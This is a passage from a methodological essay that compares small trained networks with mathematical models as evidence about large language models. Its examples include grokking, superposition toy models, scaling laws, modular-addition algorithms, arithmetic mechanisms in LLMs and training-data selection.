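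Nanda and colleagues later worked out the algorithm that networks learn for modular addition. *Omnigrok* (2022) attributes the delay to a mismatch in how the training and test losses depend on the weights, and reports a weaker form of grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, in a slightly unusual set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a race between memorizing and generalizing, whose outcome depends on the network's size. The range of sizes that reliably showed a delay shrank as the modulus grew. For moduli of 193, 197 and 199, no size tested showed a delay in all ten runs. Grokking is now less confounding than in 2022, but even small networks doing arithmetic don't always show it.

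### Looking for grokking in a language model

A language model usually goes through its pre-training text about once, so it can't memorize by repetition as the small network did. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, by comparing ten copies saved during its pre-training. They counted a text as memorized once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge.

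Li and colleagues found that the model memorized different texts at different times, with no single delayed leap across all the data. Its test scores began to improve steadily only after it had memorized enough texts, and it needed to memorize more for mathematics and programming than for the other subjects. They then matched groups of training texts with groups of similar test questions. In the four mathematics pairs they show, accuracy leapt some time after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts the model had memorized later. They call this "local grokking". During the same period, the sequences of experts that the texts passed through became more similar, which suggests that the model's internal organization was still changing after the loss had stopped falling.

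The leaps, however, are partly built in. The researchers grouped the test questions by the step at which the model's answers became consistently correct, so accuracy in each group was bound to rise around that step. This grouping did not guarantee that the leap would come after the loss had levelled off, but the researchers made that more likely by concentrating on texts that the model memorized early.

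It is also unclear what "memorized" means here. After a single pass, a model may have a low loss on a text because it learned from similar texts, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have called this generalization. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) points out that when mixture-of-experts models are evaluated after fine-tuning, the delay may not come from pre-training alone. The paper instead tests for delayed learning of grammar during pre-training, using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect.

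Li and colleagues' failure to find global grokking is more convincing than their finding of local grokking. They were looking for grokking and had adapted its definition to suit language models, but they still did not observe it globally.

### Five features in two dimensions

Grokking was an unexpected result of training. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, instead started from a hypothesis about large networks and built a small one to test whether the behavior it described was possible. They use "feature" to mean a property of the input, such as a reference to Martin Luther King, and they think networks represent each feature as a direction in a space of activations. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles to each other. They suspected that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap,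 which they call superposition. Nobody could check this directly in a language model because its features were unknown.

They therefore made up the features. In their smallest case, the input is five numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the input *x* into two numbers, *h*, and tries to recover it:

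h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each of the five columns of W is one feature's direction, b is a list of adjustable constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the total of I_i(x_i − x′_i)², where I_i is the importance of feature *i*.

A simplified calculation shows why sparsity matters. Suppose all five features are equally important, the biases are zero, and every stored direction has length 1. The network could store two features at right angles and drop three, store four as two opposite pairs and drop one, or arrange all five in a pentagon.

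| Arrangement | Loss when one feature is active, added over the five cases | Loss when all five are active |
|---|---|---|
| Two at right angles | 3 | 3 |
| Two opposite pairs | 1 | 5 |
| Pentagon | 0.95 | 5 |

Each dropped feature adds 1 to the error when it is active. In the pentagon, an active feature with value 1 adds cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to each neighbour's output. It adds cos 144° ≈ −0.81 to each of the other two, and ReLU removes these negative values. The error is therefore 2 × 0.31² ≈ 0.19 per feature, or 0.95 summed over all five. If all five are active at once, their directions cancel and the network recovers nothing. Overlapping features thus gives a lower error than dropping some of them only when features are rarely active together.

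The trained networks followed this pattern. With dense data, they stored the two most important features and ignored the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity, they stored four as two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent they stored all five as a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues assumed that features are sparse, outnumber the network's dimensions and differ in importance. They also decided that the network would store each feature as a direction. Training determined which features it stored, at what angles, and with what biases. Sparsity alone didn't guarantee superposition, since without ReLU the network never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

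The neat shapes surprised them. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, they measured each feature's share of a dimension as

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j(Ŵ_i · W_j)²,

where Ŵ_i is the direction W_i scaled to length 1. In a pentagon the share is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655) = 2/5. The measured shares clustered at such fractions, including 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. The researchers connected these shapes to an old problem about how electric charges on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel each other. This is what Morgan means by a surprise without confoundment, because they could explain the shapes from the equation they had written. Selection may also have made some of the pictures neater. Training often got stuck in two dimensions, and to get clean results the team trained such networks several times and kept the one with the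 lowest loss.

The experiment shows that a simple network can learn superposition if features are sparse and numerous. It can't show that features in frontier models are sparse and numerous, because the researchers built those properties into the experiment, so the pentagon isn't evidence for that claim. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and suspect that the geometry is partly peculiar to their toy model.

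### From the toy model to language models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used a slightly modified version of the toy model to explain why larger language models have a lower loss. They trained networks with up to 10,240 features, varied the number of dimensions *m*, and made some features more frequent than others. Elhage and colleagues had left superposition to training, but Liu, Liu and Gore controlled it through weight decay. With strong decay, the network stored only the most frequent features. "Negative" decay pushed the length of every feature's vector towards 1, so that the network stored them all.

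With weak superposition, most of the loss comes from features that the network doesn't store, so the loss depends on how common those features are. If the frequency of the *i*th feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, and the network stores the first *m* features, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). With α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only about 13 per cent.

With strong superposition, the loss comes mainly from overlaps. If a space with *m* dimensions contains far more than *m* directions, at least one pair must overlap by about 1/√m or more. The error depends on the square of the overlap, so the loss should fall as 1/m, halving when the width doubles. The lower bound is a theorem, but Liu and colleagues had to train networks to find out whether the actual overlaps would be close to it. For the more strongly represented features they were, and the loss fell roughly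 as 1/m for a wide range of frequency patterns. When the frequencies were very uneven, the loss fell faster, following a rule that the team observed but could not fully derive.

They then checked four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the weights that compute its score in the last layer. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. To separate the effect of width from the uncertainty of language itself, they fitted the loss with

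L = C/m^a + L₀,

where L₀ is the part that doesn't depend on size. They found a = 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models implied 0.88 ± 0.06. Both values are close to the predicted 1, although each is about two margins of error below it.

This is much better evidence about language models than the pentagon, because the researchers hadn't chosen the toy model's exponent to fit these models. But the result could have other explanations. Random directions in *m* dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and Liu and colleagues cite another toy model that predicts a loss proportional to 1/m because units doing the same job average out their noise. Wider language models usually have more layers too, so some of the improvement may come from depth. Liu and colleagues expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers seem to have increased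 depth more than width. Their explanation is therefore least secure for models of frontier size.

### What a surprise can justify

Parke denies that surprise has any justificatory power in principle. In a strict test of a hypothesis, researchers use controls to remove sources of surprise. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), for example, uses the superposition toy model to test a method for breaking a network into its mechanisms. Researchers know in advance what the mechanisms in that model should be, so a surprising answer would probably mean that the method had failed.

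Morgan is right, however, that an experiment must be able to surprise us. If the design forces the result, the likelihood ratio is 1. But an experiment that could have gone either way may be just as informative when it goes as expected. For instance, Liu and colleagues' language models could have had an exponent of 0.3, so the check was worth making whether or not that would have surprised anyone.

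A result isn't informative about a particular target just because the experimenter didn't build it in. Nobody forced the small transformer to grok, but its long delays before generalizing appeared when it trained on the same part of a table thousands of times, and a language model in pre-training doesn't repeat its text that way. Before anyone had looked at a large model, the result was a good reason to investigate pre-training, but it gave little reason to expect the same sudden improvement there.

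A surprising result in a small network can refute a general claim without any check on a frontier model. Suppose someone in 2021 had argued that a frontier model learns nothing more once its training loss levels off, because no network does. A single small transformer that keeps learning after that point disproves the premise. This doesn't show that frontier models keep learning too, but it removes that reason for thinking they don't. The experimenter doesn't need to show that her network resembles a frontier model, because the claim was about all networks.

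## A trained network and a mathematical model compared on one question

Morgan claims that an experiment teaches us more than a model of the same target, so the fairest test is a question that researchers have studied with both. The cases so far don't quite provide one. Developers relied on theory to copy learning rates from small networks to large ones, and a small network showed grokking well before anyone could fully explain it. Modular addition comes closer. Theorists have derived how a network could do it, experimenters have analyzed small trained networks to see how they do it, and others have since examined how language models add. The comparison still doesn't meet Roush's condition that both sides start with the same background knowledge, because the theorists knew some of what the experimenters had found.

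### Adding by rotation

The rotations that Nanda and colleagues found in their one-layer transformer are easy to follow by hand in a sum modulo 7. The numbers 0 to 6 sit at equal distances around a circle, so each step is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. Adding 5 and 4 means turning five steps and then four more. Nine steps make one full turn and two steps, so the answer is 2.

The network works with coordinates on the circle instead of angles. It represents 5 by the cosine and sine of its angle, about (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 by (−0.90, −0.43). To combine them it needs identities such as

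cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

where *w* is the angle of one step. Here that gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22, which is the cosine for 2. The network therefore has to multiply, and multiplication is not something every network does easily.

Its score for each candidate answer *c* is cos(w(a + b − c)). On a single circle the runners-up are uncomfortably close to the right answer, but they fall far behind when the network adds up the scores from several frequencies, which are circles with different steps:

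| Candidate answer to 5 + 4 (mod 7) | Step of 51.4° | Step of 102.9° | Step of 154.3° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Sums modulo 113 have 56 such frequencies, and the transformer used numbers 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues approximated the transformer's output scores with a weighted sum of five cosines, which accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores. The formula's loss on unseen sums was 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, lower than the network's 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

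### Deriving the weights

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, obtained a similar method from equations. His network has two layers and no attention. Each hidden unit takes one weight for the first number *n* and another for the second number *m*, adds them and squares the total. Gromov set these weights to cos(wn + φ₁) and cos(wm + φ₂), and the weight from the unit to each candidate answer *q* to cos(wq + φ₃). The φs are phases, which shift each wave along. Squaring supplies the multiplication, because (cos A + cos B)² contains the term

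2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

If φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃ and the phases are otherwise random, the waves that depend on n + m − q line up across the hidden units and peak at the right answer. The other waves don't line up, so they nearly cancel. A network with these weights can add without training, and wider ones are more accurate.

Gromov also trained networks, because the existence of such weights doesn't show that training will find them. The trained weights were periodic too, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero, more tightly with a version of Adam than with plain gradient descent. The trained phases also cancelled the unwanted waves better than random phases do. The same kind of network learned modular multiplication, for which Gromov had no formula. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) later made the same comparison for sums of four numbers modulo 11, and the trained weights were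 again qualitatively similar to the derived ones.

Many other weights would fit the same sums, which leaves open why training prefers periodic ones. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) answers this with a theorem about the margin. The margin is the right answer's score minus the highest wrong score, on the sum where that difference is smallest. Larger weights would increase the margin trivially, so the comparison holds their overall size fixed. In the example above, suppose the network can divide a total weight of 1 among the three circles. The margin is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38 with all the weight on one circle, about 0.80 with half on each of two, and about 1.17 with a third on each of three.

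The theorem covers networks like Gromov's with at least 4(p − 1) hidden units, where *p* is the modulus. If such a network has the largest possible margin on all the sums, each hidden unit has exactly one frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one unit. The phases also satisfy Gromov's condition, which *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) states explicitly in its restatement of the theorem.

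For *p* = 113, the theorem requires at least 448 hidden units and predicts 56 frequencies. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues had 512 hidden units but used only five frequencies. One of the theorem's predictions therefore fails even for a small transformer trained on the same task. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the transformer has attention, doesn't square its inputs, and was trained with a different penalty on large weights.

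Training is also not guaranteed to reach the largest margin. An earlier result connects the two only for the best possible solution, as the penalty on weights approaches zero, so Morwani and colleagues had to train networks to check that gradient descent gets close to that solution. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) still described the precise way the frequencies emerge during training as an open problem, and proposed that a network acquires them one after another.

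### The Clock and the Pizza

Transformers can learn to add in more than one way, so the small trained network did not settle how they do it. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) repeatedly found circles in one-layer networks trained on sums modulo 59, but some networks used them differently. It calls Nanda and colleagues' method the Clock and the alternative the Pizza.

A network using the Pizza averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, as do 12 and 4, and 10 and 6. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie towards 2 o'clock, and the midpoint of the third lies towards 8 o'clock, directly opposite. The midpoints of all pairs with this sum are on a single line through the centre, and each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. It can do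 this with absolute values, which are easier than multiplication for a network whose units set negative numbers to zero.

The method has a weakness. The numbers 11 and 5 also add up to 4 on a clock, but they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. The scores therefore depend on how far apart the two numbers are:

| Method | Score for candidate *c* |
|---|---|
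| Clock | cos(w(a + b − c)) |
| Pizza | \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| × cos(w(a + b − c)) |

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. They isolated one circle at a time in a network with attention fixed to be uniform. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, against 75 per cent for the Clock. The network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle but 91.4 per cent with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

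They then varied the strength of attention between uniform and normal. Networks with strong attention used the Clock and networks with weak attention used the Pizza, with a fairly sharp change between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to produce the Clock. Someone who found the Clock in a narrow network could therefore be wrong to expect it in a wider one with the same attention strength.

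Many networks used neither method. Of the networks that learned the task perfectly, only about 34 per cent of those with one layer and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers represented the numbers on clean circles. These figures come from networks whose attention had been weakened by random amounts, so they may not apply to ordinary transformers. They still show how much a researcher can miss by examining a single network.

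The theorists could not have discovered this variety from their equations. Gromov's and Morwani's networks have no attention, and they can multiply simply by squaring, so the equations leave out much of what determines whether a network learns the Clock or the Pizza. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods are versions of one procedure, related to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a rule for recovering a number from its remainders. At that level of description, what a researcher learned from the Clock alone would also be true of the Pizza.

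### How language models add

Language models learn from text, where numbers are mostly in decimal notation, and people ask them to do ordinary sums, which don't wrap around. A small network trained on modular addition therefore stands in for their task as well as their architecture.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B) on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got between 77 and 98 per cent right. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that each model represents a number partly by a position on a line and partly by positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a helix. For 37 + 25, the circle with period 10 can supply the last digit, since 7 + 5 ends in 2, and the circle with period 2 indicates that the answer is even.

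The test of whether GPT-J uses the helix was to run the model on a sum with the wrong first number, insert the helix version of the right number, and measure how much the score of the right answer rose. At the best layer, it rose by 7.21. Inserting the model's actual representation of the right number raised it by 8.34, and inserting a polynomial with the same number of terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no comparable effect, so the result didn't come just from fitting a flexible curve.

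"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" traces the rest of the process in GPT-J. A few attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the final position, the feedforward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. The paper concludes that the models use the Clock. But it could not isolate the step that multiplies sines and cosines, and the Pizza also begins with circles, so the evidence is stronger for the circular representation than for the Clock. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B, and the paper allows that the Clock may be one of several methods a model uses at once.

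Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, the larger with 70 billion parameters. They found that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many units each respond to a simple pattern and slightly raise the scores of suitable answers. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama computes 226 − 68, for example, one unit responds because it detects subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Others may respond because 226 is even. Together they raise the score of 158 above the scores of other answers.

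For each operation, Nikankin and colleagues examined the 3,200 most important units in the model's middle and later layers, and could classify 91 per cent of them under at least one heuristic. Deleting all the units for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent. The remaining accuracy is what we would expect if several other heuristics also supported each answer. In Pythia, deleting 25 relevant units per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

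The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A unit that responds to even numbers has a period of 2, so one team could count it as a heuristic and the other as part of the helix. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism. They based their categories on patterns that people could recognise, and they warn that models which split numbers into single digits might work differently. The teams still disagree on whether the units together carry out one procedure, and neither study settles the question.

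In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, released the year before. The study found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one estimating roughly how large the sum is and the other determining the last digit exactly. For the last digit, the model uses what *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ht0324's review of the study, calls "lookup table" features. One of these responds to inputs ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Finding the last digit is addition modulo 10, but a model can do it from a memorised table without rotating anything. When discussing another calculation in their paper for the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that their method is incomplete and may miss some of what the model computes, which could include a rotation.

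### What each stand-in predicted

| Question | Equations | Small transformers | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they represent numbers periodically? | Yes | Often | Yes, in the three models tested, along with a line |
| Which frequencies do they use? | All of them | A few, which vary between runs | Mainly periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 |
| How do they combine the numbers? | By squaring | Clock, Pizza or something else | Disputed |
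| Do they use one method or several? | One | Either, depending on the network | Probably several |
| How does the method develop? | Not covered by the margin theorem | It replaces memorised answers | Heuristics accumulate gradually |

The clearest success of both the equations and the small transformers was predicting that language models would represent numbers periodically. The small transformers did better on the number of frequencies, since language models also use only a few, but neither approach predicted which ones. Language models use periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which make sense because we write numbers in base ten, and nothing in a task modulo 113 would favour them. Someone thinking about decimal notation could have guessed these periods better than researchers using either approach.

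Small transformers also gave a better idea of how varied the methods are, but only after Zhong and colleagues trained many of them under different settings. The original network suggested one neat algorithm. If research had stopped there, the experiment would have been about as misleading as the theorem, and perhaps more persuasive because the network was a real transformer.

The evidence about development is weaker than it looks in the table. Nikankin and colleagues found no earlier mechanism that the heuristics replaced, but they began their analysis of Pythia at step 23,000 of 143,000, when the model could already do arithmetic well. Something like the small network's early memorisation could have appeared and disappeared before then.

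A different small network might have been a better guide. Quirke and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on ordinary addition of multi-digit numbers. The network processed the digits in parallel streams and used different algorithms for different positions. This is closer than the Clock to Claude's separate treatment of the last digit. The network's architecture is no more like Claude's, but the task it learned is, which supports Parker's view.

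Small transformers also supplied a useful hypothesis, which a scorecard doesn't capture. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the Clock from Nanda and colleagues and designed their tests around it. Without it, they might not have looked for rotations in a model with billions of parameters. Starting from a hypothesis is also a reason to check that the search could have failed, and the tests with polynomials and scrambled numbers checked this.

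### Choosing training data

The trained network has a clearer advantage on a more practical question. Developers want to know which of many possible collections of training text will produce the best large model. A theorist with a deep linear network can't help much, because her equations don't represent the differences between two collections of web pages. An experimenter can train a proxy model on a sample of each collection and compare the results.

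Developers instead use a scaling curve. They train models of several sizes on the same data, fit an equation to the results, and use it to predict the result at the target size. *DataDecide* (2025) compares this method with relying on one small model. The project trained models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and evaluated them on ten tests. The 25 collections form 300 pairs, and each pair can be used to check whether the small models rank the two collections in the same order as the largest models do.

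Rankings from models with 150 million parameters agreed with those from models with 1 billion in about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. None of the eight methods based on scaling curves gave better decisions for the same amount of computation.

The hit rate gives a likelihood ratio. If a small model's results favour the better of two collections 80 per cent of the time and the worse one 20 per cent of the time, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Most of the ratios in this debate are guesses, but this one comes from counting. It is an average, though. Two collections of nearly equal quality are harder to rank than two very different ones, and some tests are harder to predict than others. *DataDecide* found that results on MMLU and ARC, which consist of exam questions, took much less compute to predict than results on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most likely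 continuation of a passage. Some tests, such as SocialIQA, which covers everyday social situations, were difficult to predict at every model size.

It may seem odd that a curve fitted to several models did no better than a single model. In principle the curve has an advantage, because one collection may be better for small models and another for large ones. Suppose the losses on collections A and B are

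L_A = 2.0 + 1.0/√N and L_B = 2.2 + 0.6/√N,

where N is the size of the model relative to the smallest one. At N = 1 the losses are 3.0 and 2.8, so B looks better. They are equal at N = 4, and at N = 100 they are 2.1 and 2.26, so A is clearly better. A single small model would lead the developer to choose B, whereas accurate curves would lead her to choose A.

But she has to measure the curves, and extrapolation magnifies her errors. If she knows the shape of the curve and fits it to models of size 1 and 2, an error of 0.02 in the loss of the larger model becomes an error of about 0.06 in the prediction for size 100. If she has the shape wrong, the error may be even greater. She also has to train several models per collection instead of one. When few pairs cross over, as a hit rate of 80 per cent suggests, measuring the curves may not be worth the extra training.

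The curves are themselves fitted to trained networks, so a defender of Morgan can't claim this result as a victory for experiments over models. The comparison is between one small network and several small networks plus an assumption about how results change with size. Adding that assumption wasn't worthwhile over this range, which covers less than a sevenfold increase in parameters. Crossovers are more likely over the far larger distance to a frontier model, and the equation could become worthwhile there, as the learning-rate curve of Zhou and colleagues was.

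### When the network repeats the equations

Suppose a theorist derives that networks will represent numbers periodically, and an experimenter then finds periodic representations in a small transformer. Whether the experiment adds anything to the derivation depends on why each result might have appeared even if large language models didn't represent numbers this way.

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. If large models do represent numbers periodically, let each result have a probability of 0.9, independently of the other. If they don't, let there be a 40 per cent chance that some feature common to both stand-ins, such as the modular task, produces both results anyway. Otherwise each result appears by accident with a probability of 0.1. The probability of one result when large models lack the property is then

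0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46,

so either result alone has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.46, or about 2. The probability of both is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1² ≈ 0.41. If the two results could mislead only for separate reasons, it would be 0.46² ≈ 0.21.

| | Separate reasons for error | Shared reason for error |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio for one result | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Ratio for both results | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Factor added by the other result | 1.96 | 1.02 |
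| Belief after both, starting from 20 per cent | 49 per cent | 33 per cent |

One result alone raises the belief from 20 to 33 per cent. If the two results share a reason for error, the other result doesn't raise it further, even though the experimenter has done careful work on a real transformer.

Gromov's equations and the transformer of Nanda and colleagues share several assumptions. In both, each number is a separate symbol with no digits, the sums wrap around, and every number plays the same role. This symmetry is why periodic weights work so well. Text lacks it, since 100 is far more common than 97 and people write both in digits. If periodicity had depended entirely on the symmetry, the equations and the small network would both have led us to the same wrong conclusion about models trained on text.

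The two lines of work also share a history. Morwani and colleagues set out to explain what Nanda and colleagues had observed, and Gromov cites an earlier blog post that had already described the transformer's algorithm as something people could understand. Theorists who know the answer they want can keep changing which network they analyse, or how they measure the size of its weights, until the derivation produces it. The resulting theorem is still true, but this is a form of Boumans's built-in justification, so the theorem adds less to what the experiment had already shown.

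The trained network adds evidence where the equations rest on an assumption that it doesn't need. The margin theorem describes the best possible solution, and someone could reasonably doubt that training ever gets near it. Finding periodic weights in a trained network removes much of that doubt. It doesn't help show whether sums modulo 113 resemble the arithmetic in ordinary text, because the network was trained on the same sums that the equations describe. The network also adds evidence where its result contradicts the equations, as when it uses five frequencies instead of 56, because if a shared assumption had produced both results, they would have agreed.

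The same caution applies to the two ways of choosing training data. If a developer's 150-million-parameter model performs better when trained on one collection and her scaling curve favors the same collection, she doesn't have two independent pieces of evidence, because that model is probably one of the points on the curve. The caution also applies to the studies of language models, since Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

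To add to the evidence from equations, an experimenter should therefore find the assumption she would otherwise share with the theorist and drop it. To study addition, for example, she could train a small transformer on text in which sums appear in decimal notation, some much more often than others. If periodic representations still appeared, the symmetry of the modular task could no longer explain them.
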